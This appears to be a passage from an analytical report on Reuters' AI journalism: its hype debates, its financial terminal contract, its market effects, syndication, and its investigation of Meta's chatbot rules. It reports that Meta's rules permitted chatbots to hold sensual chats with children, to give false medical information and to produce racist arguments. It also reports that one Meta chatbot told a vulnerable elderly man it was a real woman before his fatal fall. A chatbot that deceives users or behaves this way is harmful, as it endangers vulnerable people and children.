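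Some critics think stories like the one on Q* spread hype. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, urged people to ignore "the deluge of complete nonsense about Q*" and said that every leading laboratory was working on similar methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was also sceptical. A warning that a product could threaten humanity also implies that the product is extremely powerful, an impression that a company raising money may welcome.

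Other outlets can make the problem worse. In *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, Hetzner (2023) wrote that the letter had "reignited tensions" over how fast Altman was commercialising AI, which is more than Reuters had reported. He also described the letter as sent "by the board", when Reuters had said it was addressed to the board. He left out Reuters' statement that it had not seen the letter.

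In Reuters' defence, OpenAI declined to comment on the Q* story and its spokesperson tried to distance Murati from it, which is not how companies usually promote a product. Q* also turned out to be part of an important line of research. The October story was clearly unwelcome to the companies in it. The charge of hype is fair for the first Q* headline but much weaker as a description of Reuters' AI coverage in general.

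The opposite complaint is that detached reporting makes a serious danger sound like one more opinion. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argued in Time magazine in April 2023 that the most influential responses to the threat of extinction had been denial, mockery and resignation. He was criticising society in general, but applied to Reuters, his argument would be that "some of its creators warn" is a mild way to introduce the possible end of humanity, especially next to a paragraph about share sales.

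Reuters has good reason to attribute claims about AI risk, because experts disagree about the danger and its clients include people on every side of the argument. If reporters declared the risk high, those clients would have less reason to trust the rest of its reporting. Reuters can still give an attributed warning prominence, as it did in the 2023 poll headline and the opening of the Q* story.

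That answer applies better to Reuters' wording than to its choice of what to report. Reuters could have reported the 67% result in August 2025 without taking a side. When it quotes a researcher, it could also say how common that view is among researchers. A reader who learns that Hubinger puts the risk above 10% cannot tell whether most of his colleagues would agree or think him an alarmist, and a sentence citing a survey of AI researchers would help.

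## How Reuters' AI stories reach markets and policymakers

Reuters delivered about 3.6 million stories in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A story about AI can reach traders as an alert on a financial terminal, newspaper readers on another outlet's site, or subscribers on Reuters' own site and app. Traders need the news before prices move, but a senator's staff can still use a well-documented story weeks later.

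### The terminal contract

Reuters' largest customer is the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which runs the exchange and sells market data. Banks and investment funds read Reuters on LSEG's terminals, next to live prices.

The arrangement dates from 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business to investors led by Blackstone, a private equity firm. The business agreed to pay at least $325 million a year for news over 30 years, according to FX Markets' *Blackstone and Thomson Reuters sign $20 billion deal*. In return, it gained the exclusive right to distribute Reuters news through its products. GIC, one of the buyers, said in *Blackstone-led consortium announces partnership agreement with Thomson Reuters* that Reuters would keep "complete editorial independence". LSEG later bought the business and took on the contract.

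The contract runs until 1 October 2048. It brought Reuters $398 million in 2025, or 47% of the agency's $853 million revenue and about 5% of its parent's. That sum is also the current annual minimum, which changes with consumer prices and exchange rates. The payment rose by $14 million in 2025, while Reuters' total revenue rose by $21 million.

Reuters has agreed to invest the whole fee in its own business. It needs the consent of the Founders Share Company, which protects the Trust Principles, before accepting any change that would reduce the fee. These terms give the newsroom a steady income that doesn't depend on how popular a particular story is.

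It also gives Reuters a strong reason to serve people who trade shares. That may help explain why its AI reporters cover deals, chips and company finances so closely, although many general newspapers cover them too.

### Why seconds matter

Prices change as soon as enough traders act on a piece of news, so someone who reads it half a minute after the first traders may have to pay the new price. In a Nieman Lab article excerpted in Roush's *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence* (2026), Erik Bucy and Milad Jalalian Ebrahimi wrote that a 30-second delay in reporting a central bank decision could cost traders significant sums.

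Reuters sends the main fact first as a one-line alert, then adds the article. It can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds. Fact Genie, an internal tool, suggests alerts from company press releases. Reuters has also been integrating PLX AI, an automated financial news service it bought, into its newsroom. Financial firms can get that service only through LSEG, according to A-Team Insight's *LSEG and Reuters Extend Financial and Market News Services for LSEG Customers*.

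Automation has also widened the agency's coverage. Reuters launched AI-driven summaries of company earnings in July 2025 and has since added more than 3,600 companies, its chief technology officer, Ramachandran, reports in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*. Ramachandran says the tools have to be both fast and correct but gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell from this account how often a wrong headline reaches a trader.

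These tools are most useful for scheduled announcements, such as Nvidia's quarterly results. They help much less with exclusives, because there is no press release for a program to read. Reporters may work on an exclusive for months, and the finished story then reaches the terminals in seconds.

### Whether the stories move prices

Reuters published an exclusive on OpenAI's chip project with Broadcom on 29 October 2024, during US trading hours. Broadcom's shares jumped after the report and closed about 4% higher.

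The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, also rose that day, by just under 1% to a record close, and investors were waiting for results from Google's parent company that evening. Broadcom still beat the index by about three percentage points. The Reuters story is the most likely reason for most of that gap, because it named Broadcom as the partner of a very large chip buyer and the jump followed publication.

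Researchers use large samples to measure how often prices jump after a story, because one successful exclusive can't show that. People also remember the stories that were followed by a jump and forget the many that were not.

Steven Heston and Nitish Sinha published one such study in 2017. They used Thomson Reuters software to score how positive or negative more than 900,000 news stories were, then checked whether the scores predicted share returns. One day's news predicted returns for only a day or two, but a week's news predicted them for about three months. Prices responded quickly to good news and more slowly to bad news.

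Axel Groß-Klußmann and Nikolaus Hautsch looked at much shorter periods in a 2011 study, measuring trading in London shares at 20-second intervals. They used Reuters software that rated the relevance and tone of company news. Prices, volatility and trading volume changed clearly after news that the software rated as relevant. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which reduced the profit from trading on the news.

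The studies support the agency's concern with speed. They are weaker evidence that the reporting itself moves prices, because the same event can cause both a news story and a change in share price. The Broadcom case is clearer evidence of this effect, since the companies had announced nothing and the news came from the report itself. Neither study was about AI stories or tested whether a warning about extinction affects an AI company's shares.

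### Other newsrooms and Reuters' own readers

Reuters' AI coverage reaches well beyond its own site through syndication, in which other outlets publish its stories under licence. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) brought Horwitz's investigation of Meta's chatbots to readers in Pakistan, and Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* brought it to readers in Canada.

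A client's editor can change how strong the evidence in a Reuters story appears without changing the facts. In its opening sentence, Global News puts quotation marks around the words "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", so readers can see that they come from Meta's document. Dawn prints the same words without quotation marks, which makes them look like the reporter's summary.

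Outlets can also write their own versions, as The Next Web did within hours of the October 2026 story on outside evaluators. This spreads the findings further but adds another chance for mistakes.

Reuters' customers include outlets with very different politics. Its parent disclosed that a subsidiary sold Reuters text and video to a broadcaster in Iran in 2025 for about $625,000. The sale was exempt from US sanctions because it involved information.

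Thomson Reuters' *Sally Buzbee joins Reuters as News Editor* (2024) describes Reuters as "reaching billions of people worldwide every day", but doesn't explain how they were counted. Taken literally, that means at least two billion people, or about a quarter of the world's population. The figure may be plausible if it includes everyone who could see a Reuters photograph or video on another outlet, but it doesn't show how many people read an article on AI.

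Independent readership figures would have problems too. The best-known international survey of news audiences, the Digital News Report, comes from the Reuters Institute in Oxford, which receives funding from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the company's charitable arm. Surveys also tend to ask people which news brands they use. Someone who read the Meta investigation in Dawn might not remember that Reuters wrote it, so a survey could easily undercount the agency's readers.

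Reuters also has its own subscription site and app, where it can publish a long investigation in full, with its own headline and presentation. This gives others a stable version to cite.

AI products are becoming another way for Reuters' reporting to reach readers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may be relying on that reporting without opening a Reuters article. Reuters' revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by higher income from licensing news to train AI, according to trend's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026).

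### The investigation of Meta's chatbot rules

Jeff Horwitz's investigation, published on 14 August 2025, is the clearest case of a Reuters AI story drawing a political response. The story, *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025), was based on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products.

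Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, reports that they permitted a chatbot to describe a child's body as "a work of art". The rules did bar chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

Other passages allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". They also let a chatbot invent damaging claims about a public figure if it added that the claims were untrue.

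The document was strong evidence of what Meta had approved, but less so of what children had experienced, because it described the outer limits of acceptable behaviour and not how often chatbots reached them. In a separate story the same day, Horwitz described the real case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems who had a fatal fall while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

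Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those examples erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised some of the other passages Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version.

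The story also raised the legal question of whether Section 230, a US provision that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, covers what chatbots write. In the article, Evelyn Douek, a law professor who studies online speech, distinguished between letting a user post troubling material and producing it (Stanford Law School, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, 2025). A chatbot's answer looks more like producing it. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who helped write Section 230, said it should not protect AI chatbots.

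Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the day after publication. Hawley (2025) told the company to preserve its records and hand over documents "so Congress can investigate these troubling practices". He complained that Meta had retracted the rules only after they came to light. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, also supported an investigation.

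Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, also wrote to Meta. His footnotes cite Horwitz's article next to a letter about chatbots that he had sent Zuckerberg in September 2023, so Reuters gave him new evidence for a concern he already had. The article seems to have had a larger effect on Hawley's timing, since Hawley wrote within a day and built his demands around it.

At the end of August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Meta, OpenAI and several other companies to provide information about companion chatbots. Hawley held a hearing that month, and in October he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

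Reuters was only one influence on these events. Parents had already sued another company, Character.AI, over harm to their children, and some campaigned for new laws. The FTC's inquiry covered companies that Horwitz's story had not mentioned.

US state lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, warned that the bills could create a confusing patchwork of rules and fail to protect children. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products from the laws.

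That same month Meta agreed to major changes in how minors can use Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, 2026). Meta was then defending itself against many lawsuits over child safety (Associated Press, *Meta defends its child safety efforts*, 2026), and dozens of states had sued it in 2023, almost two years before Horwitz's story, so the changes should not be credited to him.

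There is good evidence that Reuters' AI reporting has been read, been cited and changed a decision, though the evidence for each kind of influence involves different people. The senators' letters show that their offices knew of the reporting and used it. The best evidence of a changed decision comes from Meta, which removed the rules on romantic role-play after Horwitz's questions and before the story was published. The evidence suggests that the reporting also contributed to the later inquiries and bills, but how much is unknown.

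Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize for their work on Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* praises their reporting on the company's willingness to expose users, including children, to "scams and AI manipulation". The award recognises the quality of the journalism and doesn't show what political effect it had.

### When the decision comes before the story

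Policy decisions often prompt Reuters' reporting on export controls. When Freifeld and Potkin revealed the US order to TSMC in November 2024, officials had already made the decision, so the story could not have caused it. The agency's December 2023 report on the EU's AI Act also followed a deal between the negotiators.

Such a story can still affect what happens next. Companies can prepare for a restriction once they know about it, and politicians can call for it to be tighter or looser. The people who disclose a decision may want to prompt these reactions, so readers have another reason to care who an anonymous source might be.

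Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad, before Washington had restricted the practice. The story could alert officials to a gap in the rules, or help companies that want to rent chips before the gap closes. If Washington does restrict the rentals, the timing alone won't show that the story was the cause, because the companies already expected new limits.
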